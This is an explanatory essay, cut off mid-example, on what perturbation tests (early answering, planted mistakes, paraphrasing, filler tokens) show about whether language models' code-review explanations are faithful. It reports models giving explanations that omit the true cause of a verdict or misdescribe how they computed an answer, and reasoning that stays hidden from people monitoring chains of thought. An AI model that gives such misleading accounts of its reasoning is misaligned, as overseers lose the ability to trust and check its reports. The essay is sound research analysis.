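# What perturbation tests can and cannot show about the faithfulness of a language model's code explanations

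## Verdicts, explanations and the tests that edit them

Large language models review programs as well as write them. Given some code and a description of what it should do, a model returns a verdict, which is its final judgement about the program ("correct", "equivalent", "terminates"). Usually it adds an explanation, the text it gives as its reasons. A negative verdict can block a change, and whoever repairs the code starts from the explanation. But an explanation can describe a bug well without describing how the model reached its verdict. To find out whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict, researchers run perturbation tests, in which they edit one part of the model's input or reasoning and record whether the verdict changes.

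Take a Python function that should return the largest item of a non-empty list of integers:

```python
def largest(items):
    m = 0
    for x in items:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The function correctly returns the largest item in a list unless every item is negative. A model reviews it and gives the verdict "incorrect". Its explanation is that `m` starts at 0, so the function returns 0 for `[-3, -1]` instead of -1.

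Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave this kind of task to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model read a requirement and a Python function, which was either correct or had a known bug, and answered yes or no. One prompt asked only for the answer, while another also required a short explanation after it. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct functions when asked only for the answer and 58.5% when also asked for an explanation.

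Asking a model for an explanation can evidently change its verdict. The text of an explanation written after the verdict cannot have affected it, because a language model writes from left to right. A chain of thought, which is an explanation written step by step before the verdict, could have affected it. Whether it did has to be tested, because the order alone doesn't show influence.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

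*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Many later papers on the subject cite this definition. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation persuasive, and wrongly takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

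The same thing can happen with the function above. Suppose a comment over the code reads "old version, fails tests", and the model's verdict comes from that comment. The model still writes that `m` starts at 0 and that `[-3, -1]` gives the wrong result. Both claims are true of the code, and a reviewer would find them convincing, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the comment that produced the verdict.

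An explanation is correct if its claims about the code are true, which is another separate property. Suppose the model misreads the loop as skipping the last item, rejects the function for that reason, and writes that `[1, 5]` gives 1. The function actually returns 5, so the explanation is false, and the verdict is right by luck. But the explanation is faithful because it reports the faulty reasoning the model actually used.

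In Jin and Chen's data, many explanations are wrong even though the verdict is right. In one case, a model was right to reject a digit-counting function and to predict wrong output, but it blamed missing logic when the fault was a wrong value in the loop condition. Among the buggy HumanEval functions that GPT-4o rejected, its explanations matched the known symptom 98.2% of the time but the known type of bug only 59.1% of the time, with GPT-4o itself as the grader. These figures can't show whether the explanations were faithful, because a wrong diagnosis may accurately report the model's wrong reasoning.

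Jacovi and Goldberg used the distinction to argue that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also argued against using answer keys, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and graders with a key tend to focus on what the model should have done. That leaves the model's behaviour as evidence. Erasure, an older method they describe, tests this behaviour by editing the input. Researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as important and expect the decision to change, or delete the unimportant ones and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that this method assumes each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they did not endorse.

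They also wanted faithfulness measured by degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some input. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

More recently, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into parts in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each step of the explanation should matter to the conclusion, so if negating a step doesn't change the answer, that counts against the explanation. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the explanation should disclose every critical cause. They say that soundness, meaning valid reasoning, is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but Barez and colleagues then list soundness among the conditions they consider jointly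 necessary, which does not fit it.

Reliance means that the verdict depends causally on the text of the explanation. A post-hoc rationalization is an explanation written to justify a verdict that the model had already reached on other grounds, as when the comment determines the verdict and the model then writes about `m`. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "pre-committed answer" for any answer that the model fixes before the chain of thought, including one like this, whatever the grounds.

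The broader usage matters because an early verdict does not by itself make the explanation false. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted that reasoning can be faithful even when it comes after the conclusion, and that coming first does not guarantee faithfulness. A model might detect the fault in `m = 0` while reading the code, settle on "incorrect" before writing a word, and then report exactly that fault. The report is accurate, so the explanation is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. It fails on a strict reading of Barez and colleagues, because the verdict does not rely on the written steps. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, go further and measure faithfulness as reliance. The difference between an accurate explanation and one the verdict relies on is one reason the usual reading of perturbation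 tests may fail.

### Where an edit can go

An edit to the explanation does not change the program. For example, a researcher might replace "`m` starts at 0" with "`m` starts at the first item". This is a harmful edit because it makes the explanation wrong. Replacing it with "`m` is 0 at the outset" is a neutral edit because it keeps the meaning. After either edit, the model continues from the edited text or gives its verdict immediately.

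When a test edits the code, the model has to write a new explanation. The edit may preserve the function's behaviour, as renaming `m` to `best` does, or change it, as when replacing `m = 0` with `m = items[0]` fixes the bug. Such edits raise separate problems, which are better discussed with the tests on code.

A researcher can also leave the code unchanged and edit the question around it, for instance by adding "The author is fairly sure this function is fine." The researcher then checks whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the remark.

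Invariance, a verdict that stays the same after the edit, is a warning sign when the test damages the explanation, while sensitivity, a verdict that changes, is a warning sign when the test adds an irrelevant remark to the question. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, use the term "ignored reasoning" when the answer survives damage to the chain of thought. They use "biased reasoning" when something in the question sways the answer and the explanation never mentions it.

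Sensitivity can also show in the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. If $a$ is the original answer, $x$ the question, $c$ the chain of thought and $c'$ the edited chain, Resck and colleagues compute

$$\Delta \log p = \log P(a \mid x, c) - \log P(a \mid x, c').$$

If an edit lowers the probability of "incorrect" from 0.98 to 0.70, the verdict stays the same, but the measure comes to about 0.34 (using natural logarithms). A count of changed verdicts would miss this effect.

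### The four edits of 2023

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, introduced four chain-of-thought edits that researchers still use. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks, which covered science, algebra, logic and general knowledge but not code. They meant each test to rule out one way a chain of thought might be unfaithful, and did not offer any of them as proof of faithfulness.

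Their chains averaged four sentences. The explanation of the faulty function also has four sentences: "`m` starts at 0. The loop replaces `m` only with a larger item. For `[-3, -1]` no item is larger than 0, so the function returns 0. The right result is -1, so the function is incorrect."

**Early answering.** Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought after each sentence, beginning with an empty chain, and had the model answer from what remained. They compared that answer with the one the model gave after the full text. Frequent matches were a bad sign, because the model had presumably settled its answer before writing the later sentences. For the function, a researcher would ask for the verdict with only "`m` starts at 0" as the explanation, then with no explanation at all. If the model answers "incorrect" each time, the usual reading is that the explanation was post-hoc.

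The researchers scored each task by plotting how often the model's answer matched the one it gave with the full chain of thought against the share of the chain they kept, then taking the area above the curve. A score of 0 means cutting the chain never changed the answer. Algebra word problems scored 0.44, and the easier of two sets of school science questions scored 0.02. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three science sets.

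In the **adding mistakes** test, a separate language model rewrote one sentence of the chain of thought to contain an error. The model being tested received the chain up to and including that sentence, wrote the rest, and answered. An unchanged answer was again a bad sign, because it suggested that the model was not using its stated reasoning. In one example, a question about television ownership, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model carried the error through to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

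For the function, the faulty sentence could be "`m` starts at the first item". If the model follows that sentence, it will work out that the function returns -1 for `[-3, -1]` and should answer "correct". If it still answers "incorrect", it would count as ignoring the explanation. The scores ranked the tasks in almost the same order as early answering had, from 0.52 for the algebra problems down to 0.07 for the easy science questions.

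**Paraphrasing.** This edit tests for encoded reasoning, in which word choice or punctuation carries information that helps the model but that human readers cannot see. A language model reworded the opening sentences of the chain without seeing the question, so that it would not work the right answer into the new wording. The assistant then wrote the remaining sentences and answered. Lanham and colleagues left the end of the chain unchanged because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and rewording them would give it back to the model. Rewording would destroy any encoded information and lower accuracy, so a drop was a bad sign here, unlike in the earlier edits. Accuracy barely moved on almost all the tasks.

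Paraphrasing changes "`m` starts at 0" to "the variable `m` has the initial value zero", and the verdict on the function should stay "incorrect". The test compares accuracy over many programs, so one program would show little. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) interpreted the test the same way in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They trained a small model to write its reasoning in a fixed code and used paraphrasing to look for dependence on wording.

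**Filler tokens.** The last edit removes the chain's content. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with a row of dots of varying length, had the model answer straight after it, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when given no chain. A gain would be a bad sign. Dots contain no reasoning, but they give the model more text positions over which to compute before it answers, so a gain would mean that it was doing useful work that never appears in words. For the faulty function, the model would see the code, then dots, then the request for a verdict. If dots raised the share of right verdicts over a large set of programs, the model might also be doing useful work that goes undescribed when it writes an explanation of the same length.

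The 2023 finding that the dots brought no gain no longer holds for many current models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. Every kind of filler tested helped Qwen3-235B count the variables assigned in a short code snippet. This is the closest of these results to code review, though counting variables is very different from judging correctness. A gain is also not always a sign of hidden work on the problem, since on one multiplication test it persisted when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from drawing on the question.

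Later researchers have kept the names of these edits more consistently than the procedures. Cox and colleagues also replaced the chain with an ellipsis, but they compared the result with the model's original answer, so they treated an unchanged answer as the bad sign. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no questions, none about code. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, removing the chain changed at most 20% of the answers. On one task, spotting anachronisms, substituting a misleading chain changed more than half of every model's answers. Cox and colleagues concluded that removal shows whether a model needs its explanation, while substitution shows whether a contrary text can override an answer the model already has.

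Resck and colleagues ran all four edits on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They cut the chain once, after its first third, and introduced mistakes by replacing a single word with its antonym. Their paraphrases altered the text so much that they changed the answer twice as often as the deliberate mistakes did. The researchers ended up counting paraphrase as a harmful edit and treating a changed answer after it as evidence of faithfulness, the opposite of Lanham and colleagues' interpretation.

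## From a test result to a claim about faithfulness

Suppose a researcher damages the explanation of `largest`, replacing "`m` starts at 0" with "`m` starts at the first item", and the model still answers "incorrect". The usual conclusion is that the explanation was a post-hoc rationalization. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The edit made the explanation wrong and changed nothing else that could affect the verdict.
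2. A model that relied on its explanation would have changed its verdict.
3. This model kept its verdict.
4. Therefore it did not rely on its explanation.
5. Therefore the explanation is a post-hoc rationalization.

If the three premises hold, the model did not rely on its explanation. Calling the explanation a rationalization also requires the premise that whenever a verdict does not rely on the explanation, the model had already reached that verdict on other grounds.

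### Where the argument can break

An edit can do less than the researcher intended. Lanham and colleagues judged that the model they used to add mistakes to the chain of thought produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the edited chain of thought may have contained no error, so a model could have followed it closely and still given the same answer.

An edit can also change a model's answer for reasons other than the content of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, found that raw rates of changed decisions greatly overstated dependence on the chain of thought, because disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change behaviour. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler still showed a modest but statistically reliable dependence. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that when an edited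 chain is one the model would be unlikely to write itself, the answer may change because the text is strange. They call separating this effect from real dependence an open challenge. Because such edits produce changed verdicts, they mainly weaken the opposite inference, from a changed verdict to reliance.

The premise that a model relying on its explanation would have changed its verdict is harder to defend. In the example, the model can still see the code, which contains `m = 0`. A model that had been using its explanation could notice the contradiction, disregard the false sentence and answer "incorrect". The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, compares the model to a person whose voice is controlled by a machine. The machine makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then starts a sentence about the main language of Paris and releases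 them before the last word. If they say "French", the experimenter scores them as unfaithful. Cox and colleagues concede that giving the answer the model knows to be correct is perhaps the preferred behaviour, even though such a test counts it as unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that adding mistakes to a chain of thought tests faithfulness only if the model needs the chain to answer correctly. On the easiest of Lanham and colleagues' three school science sets, the chain raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that ignores a planted mistake there may be answering from the question alone. Barez and colleagues add that a model can have several internal routes to the same answer, so when an edit blocks one, another can take over. The written step may still have contributed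 to the answer in the original run.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to avoid this problem by damaging one step, cutting the chain there and making the model continue from the damaged text. Their reason was that asking for the answer in a new turn would let the model work it out again from the question. But the question stays in the model's context either way. In their own example of a self-correction, the model writes that "the problem says 3, not 7", which it could only have got from the question.

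Jia and Mu hold that if the model recovers the correct answer, the written chain did not causally determine the output. This is a reasonable description of the edited run, but a code reviewer wants to know about the unedited run, which had no planted error to recover from. Defining reliance as "this edit changes the verdict" would make the premise true by definition, but then "the model did not rely on its explanation" would only repeat the test result.

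A perturbation test is easier to interpret when we know exactly which verdict the edited text implies. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov et al., 2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate answers into a decision. In one, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a student's chemistry answer and then gives a score. The researchers flip entries in the rubric, recompute the score and check whether the model's score changes to match. A match before the edit isn't enough, because the model might have reached the same score directly from the student's answer. Even with a known verdict, a model can still repair the edited text instead of following it.

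Models usually sample their output at random, so the same unedited input can give "incorrect" on one run and "correct" on the next. If the verdict stays the same in a single run after an edit, that may be chance. The edit may also have lowered the verdict's probability without changing the verdict.

Even if the model did not rely on its explanation, it may not have been rationalizing. It might have had no settled verdict before the explanation and worked one out from the code only when asked, or it might have settled on a verdict early and then reported its grounds accurately. Lanham and colleagues' wording is more careful than much later usage. They wrote that there is "no strong reason to believe" that post-hoc reasoning would be faithful, which removes a reason to trust the explanation but does not show that it is false.

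### Reliance and accurate reporting are separate links

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) represents the causes of an answer with three arrows. One runs from the question (here the code and the request for a verdict) to the explanation, another from the explanation to the verdict, and a third directly from the question to the verdict. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul and colleagues, 2024) measures the direct route and the route through the explanation separately. It compares the effect of changing the problem while keeping the reasoning fixed with the effect of keeping the problem fixed while giving the model reasoning written for a different problem.

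*CASE* (2026) calls a process faithful only if the question influences the answer solely through the chain of thought, which rules out a direct arrow from question to answer. By that definition, a model is unfaithful if it looks back at the code to check a step before giving its verdict, though most people would call that careful reviewing.

The picture also leaves out the model's internal computation. The question sets off that computation, which produces the explanation and may also produce the verdict directly. This gives two links to test. Reliance is the link from the explanation to the verdict. Accurate reporting, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness, concerns the link from the internal computation to the explanation.

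Editing the explanation can test only whether the model relies on it. The researcher replaces text the model wrote with text that didn't come from the model's computation. The model's response therefore shows how it uses the text it is given, but not where the original text came from. Jia and Mu accept this limit and make claims only about the link from the chain to the answer.

An explanation can be accurate even if the verdict doesn't rely on it. For example, the model may have reached the verdict "incorrect" because of `m = 0` before writing an explanation that reports that fault. nostalgebraist expects this on easy questions, where the chain of thought and the answer both reflect information the model already has. Harmful edits to the explanation would not change the verdict, so someone interpreting the test in the usual way would wrongly call the explanation a rationalization. A verdict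 can never rely on an explanation written after it, but that explanation may still be accurate.

A verdict can also rely on an explanation that doesn't accurately report what led to it. Suppose the comment "old version, fails tests" appears above the corrected function, which starts with `m = items[0]`, and leads the model to expect a fault. The model writes that the loop skips the last item and concludes from this sentence that the function is incorrect. If a researcher corrects the sentence, the verdict changes to "correct". The verdict relied completely on the text, but the explanation never mentions the comment that caused the model to write it. Barez and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic, in which someone plants the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in a question about a triangle's perimeter. A model may copy the false total into its last step and answer 32 without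 mentioning the planted line.

They also cite a case in which the model's report was itself false. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined something like a lookup table with calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This description came after the answer, so editing it could not have revealed the mismatch.

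One comparison by Jia, Benton and Easley suggests that measurements of the two links can also disagree. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B hard science questions with a hint, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Qwen acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the chain of thought shifted Qwen's answer probabilities less than DeepSeek's, so Qwen appeared to depend less on its chain even though it disclosed more. The researchers attributed this to a bias in the measure, and a second, gradient-based measure ranked the models as they expected. With only two models and no code, it is hard to say whether they are right. But they had already argued that a chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit something important from the question, so a measure of necessity need not rank models by how much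 they disclose.

The distinction also helps with a dispute over what perturbation tests measure. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because different parts of the network may produce the answer and the explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if an edit to the input changes the output, the model's true reasoning process depends on that input. This is correct, but a faithfulness test must also check whether the explanation reports that dependence. That paper's own test does both, while a test that edits only the explanation omits this check.

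### How much an unchanged verdict is worth

Since a relying model can keep its verdict after a harmful edit, the result is a matter of probabilities. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Say a researcher starts with a 0.30 probability that the model ignores its explanation and 0.70 that it relies on it. A model that ignores its explanation keeps its verdict after the edit with probability 0.95, the rest being random variation. Let $r$ be the probability that a relying model keeps its verdict. After one unchanged verdict, Bayes' theorem gives

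$$P(\text{ignores} \mid \text{invariant}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times r}.$$

If models that rely on their explanations almost always follow the damaged text, so that $r = 0.10$, the probability that the model ignores its explanation rises from 0.30 to about 0.80. If they often repair the error, so that $r = 0.70$, it rises only to about 0.37. The model, the edit and the result are the same in both cases, and only the assumed behavior of relying models differs. At $r = 0.95$, the result leaves the probability at 0.30.

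Repeating the test may help less than it seems. With $r = 0.70$, five unchanged verdicts after five different edits would raise the probability to about 0.66 if the results were independent, but they probably are not. A model that can detect the fault in `m = 0` on its own can repair all five errors for the same reason, so the later edits add little evidence.

The researcher can learn more from a changed verdict. With $r = 0.70$, a relying model changes its verdict 30% of the time and an ignoring model 5%, so one change lowers the probability that the model ignores its explanation from 0.30 to about 0.07. This drop depends on the 5% figure. If the edits are so disruptive that an ignoring model also changes its verdict 30% of the time, a change is no evidence either way, the problem *Why2Speak* found with raw rates.

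Studies rarely measure $r$, because doing so requires models that are already known to rely on their explanations. The rate at which a model repairs errors can't replace it, because that rate includes cases where the model hadn't relied on the original chain. This applies to the 27% of continuations from Gemma-2-9B that Jia and Mu's automated judge labelled as self-corrections. $r$ should also vary with the edit. A model can repair a false statement about a line of code it can see much more easily than a wrong value in the middle of a long trace through a loop. A value of $r$ measured on mathematics questions therefore may not hold for code review.

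### When two mechanisms give the same responses

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the case in which a test gives no evidence about faithfulness. The model's responses to a fixed family of edits, $\mathcal{I}$, form its response profile, $R_{\mathcal{I}}(M)$, where $M$ is the mechanism that produces the responses. A behavioural detector is any function $g$ that takes this profile and returns a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. It can be a simple count of changed verdicts or a large neural network, as long as the profile is its only input.

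Now take a faithful mechanism $M_f$ and an epiphenomenal one $M_u$, meaning one whose explanation plays no part in producing the answer. If both have the same profile, then

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(M_f) = R_{\mathcal{I}}(M_u) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(R_{\mathcal{I}}(M_f)) = g(R_{\mathcal{I}}(M_u)).$$

No behavioural detector can distinguish the two mechanisms, however well trained, because a function given the same input twice returns the same output. Running more tests from the same family does not help.

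The theorem assumes that the two mechanisms' responses match on every edit in the family. It does not show that such pairs are common among real models, or that any particular test has involved one. If the responses differ on even one edit, a detector could in principle use the difference. The result is therefore a limit on what a given set of edits can reveal, and Mohammad and colleagues note that a richer set may distinguish the mechanisms.

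The same reasoning applies to any two mechanisms that respond identically, including two that rely equally on their explanations. For example, two models might see the comment "old version, fails tests" above the original, faulty `largest`, write the same four sentences about `m`, and draw their verdicts from them. The first found the fault by reading the code, while the second looked for a fault only because of the comment and would otherwise have approved the function. If both use the text in the same way, they respond identically to every edit to the four sentences, so no score based on those edits can show that the second model's explanation leaves out a cause. Deleting the comment and rerunning the models distinguishes them, because the first still answers "incorrect" and the second now answers "correct".

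Mohammad and colleagues also prove that a detector with access to a model's internal states can distinguish two mechanisms whose responses match, if some internal measurement differs between them. The proof does not provide a way to find that measurement, and the researchers warn that internal evidence has its own assumptions and failure modes. Internal evidence can also differ from the results of editing text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on artificial lookup problems. Editing a written step changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, while replacing the model's internal representation of that step did so in 76.9%.

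## When the verdict stays the same after the explanation is damaged

The verdict on `largest` can stay the same for at least five reasons after a sentence in the explanation is made false, for example by changing the first sentence to "`m` starts at the first item". The model may base its verdict on the code alone. It may correct the false sentence by writing "but the code sets `m` to 0". It may use the right starting value without mentioning the wrong one. The other three sentences may be enough for the verdict. And if the edit comes late in the explanation, earlier, unedited sentences may already have determined the verdict. In the first case, the model clearly doesn't rely on its explanation, but in the other four, the original verdict may well have depended on it.

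### Ignoring an error or correcting it

Jia and Mu tried to count some of these outcomes, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). None of the tasks was code review. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, then damaged one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On the other two they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right.

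They sorted 21,238 continuations into three outcomes. In error propagation, the model ended with a wrong answer. In self-correction, it reached the right answer after showing that it had detected the error, and in silent bypass it reached the right answer with no such sign.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
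| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy before the edit | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

The model still gave the right answer after about 96% of the edits on the easiest set and 59% on the hardest. The BBH figure for error propagation is probably too high, because the automatic scorer misread some answers, usually by picking up a stray letter "A". Human annotators found wrong answers in 24% of a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

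Jia and Mu attribute the differences almost entirely to how hard the task is for the model. Changing numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BBH. But on the same BBH task, false claims in words led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time, so the kind of edit can also matter a great deal. For code, this suggests that a wrong value in a trace through a loop would be more likely to lead to a wrong answer than a false remark about what the function is for.

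Telling whether a model had corrected the error or ignored it was much harder than spotting wrong answers. Jia and Mu had a language model label the 15,336 continuations that had ended correctly, using four versions of its instructions. The share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version.

Most of that range comes from how the instructions classify silent repair. In one example, the damaged step contains the false statement "not(True) evaluates to True", but the model then uses the correct value, False, without comment. The study's main instructions classify this as a correction, while a stricter version classifies it as a bypass. The same problem would arise with `largest` if the model read "`m` starts at the first item" and continued "for `[-3, -1]` no item is larger than 0". The model would have used the correct starting value, but the text wouldn't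 show whether it had detected the error or ignored the sentence.

Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. They counted a continuation as a self-correction only if its text showed that the model had seen the error, so they reclassified 86 of 119 supposed self-corrections as silent bypass. Their agreement makes the label reliable, but the label doesn't measure what happened inside the model. The 94.5% for GSM8K is therefore the rate at which Gemma reached the right answer without commenting on the error, which could be much higher than the rate at which it ignored its reasoning.

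### Whether a model should follow a false explanation

There is a good case for overriding the text. In the Paris example, the person whose voice a machine controlled can be consistent only by giving a false answer, so a test that scores "French" as unfaithful penalises honesty. The case is even stronger for a code reviewer. The model has the program in front of it, and approving a faulty function because someone inserted a false sentence would be a serious mistake.

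Anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning still loses information. Jia and Mu point out that when a chain of thought does not drive the answer, errors in the chain cause false alarms, and a chain without errors may hide a shortcut. Someone who reads "`m` starts at the first item" followed by "incorrect" cannot tell what the verdict is based on. On hard tasks, where the model does follow the chain, a monitor can in principle catch an error, but only if it acts before the model answers.

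These two positions are compatible because one is about how a model should behave and the other is about what a reader can learn from it. The loss to a reader matters most if models also override their own mistakes, and we can't tell from planted errors how often they do.

If capable models override false reasoning, a score that counts overriding as unfaithful will partly measure capability. Lanham and colleagues had found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its chain of thought more than both smaller and larger models did. Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three other model families and reproduced the pattern under some conditions. But a weak model that favours one answer option will often choose it with or without a chain of thought, and this preference makes the model look unfaithful.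 When Bentham and colleagues adjusted for such preferences, the apparent unfaithfulness of the smaller models fell sharply. The adjusted score also tracked accuracy closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.74, meaning that accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the score's variation. They doubted that it was a valid measure of faithfulness.

### Repair without acknowledgement

Silent repair seems to be common in models trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave math problems to four open-weight models and planted an arithmetic error at the start of the chain of thought. The models were Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models finish their chain of thought and then write a short worked answer, and the researchers scored the two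 parts separately.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model carried it through the chain to a total of $20, but its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, with no mention of the change.

The R1 models recovered like this in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K they corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and silently in 20.1%.

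Phan and colleagues attribute the recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model disregards its chain and solves the problem again while writing the final answer. They tested this with two controls. One removed the question, so that the model had only the damaged chain to work from, and the other forced the final answer to begin "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery became less common but did not disappear:

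| Model and problems | Original test | Question removed | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, GSM8K | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-32B, GSM8K | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-32B, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 32.2% |

The researchers took this to mean that the models were not bypassing the chain. But neither control rules out that the models solved the problem again, because the chain restates the numbers. In the egg problem with the question removed, the model could still read that there were 16 eggs, that the woman used 3 and then 4, and that each sold for $2. In its final answer, it took those numbers from the chain and redid the addition. So it used the chain as a source of facts but did not accept the chain's result. The forced opening is an even weaker control, because the question remains in view and a model can write "Based on my thinking above" before any calculation.

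Another of their variants fits the simpler explanation. When they ended the chain immediately after the planted error, Qwen3-4B's silent recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 20.1% to 80.5%. The model could no longer reason in the chain, so it apparently solved the problem in the answer instead.

Phan and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity when it wrote recovered answers and when it wrote ordinary ones, and called the average difference a "critique vector". Adding this vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the damaged GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it cut accuracy to just above 50%, so something in the difference evidently affects recovery. However, they measured the difference over the words of the final answer, when a recovering model is already redoing the calculation, so it could reflect the reworking as much as any earlier detection of the error.

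It is unclear how far these rates apply to code review. A verdict such as "incorrect" is too short to show any reworking, so a model that silently repaired "`m` starts at the first item" would have to do so internally or in the sentences after the edit.

The same study suggests that models override planted errors far more often than their own. With no planted error, R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion in its chain on 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, and it gave the right final answer to only about one in nine of those. This is expected because a planted error usually falls in a problem the model can solve, while its own errors fall in problems it finds hard. A test with planted errors may therefore make the chain look less important than it is in ordinary use.

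### Several steps that each suffice

A verdict can depend on an explanation without depending on any single sentence in it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "step necessity". They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, from film reviews to medical questions, none of which involved code.

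The open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 reportedly solved 2% of GSM8K problems when asked for the answer alone and 96% when it reasoned first. This 94-point gain shows that the chain of thought contributed to its answers. Yet step necessity on GSM8K was only 1.4%, which would usually be taken to mean that the model hardly used its chain of thought.

Basu and Chakraborty recognise this and don't call Kimi's mathematical reasoning decorative. They use "decoration" for reasoning that neither raises accuracy nor contains necessary steps, and "scaffolding" for cases like Kimi's, where they say the structure helps but the particular steps are arbitrary. They apply these terms inconsistently, describing DeepSeek-V3.2 as "uniformly decorative" although its chain raised its GSM8K accuracy by 55 points. The deletions also can't establish that the steps in a "scaffolding" case are arbitrary, because the answer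 would survive just as well if essential content were repeated across steps.

The 94 points need some caution because, without a chain, Kimi also scored only 3% at deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty tried three formats for the request and concluded that format was not the problem. But a model that merely lacked the ability would still guess right about half the time, so the 3% probably means that Kimi often gave no answer the scorer could read.

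On GSM8K, Kimi recovered the answer 90.9% of the time when it saw the problem with just one sentence of its reasoning. Few single sentences in a worked solution contain enough to finish the problem, so the model probably redid much of the work. If it did the same after a deletion, the 1.4% would be weak evidence of how it had used the original chain.

Even with perfect measurements, deleting one sentence at a time would miss redundancy. Suppose the explanation of `largest` contains these two sentences:

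- "`m` starts at 0, so no negative item can replace it."
- "On `[-3, -1]` the function returns 0 instead of -1."

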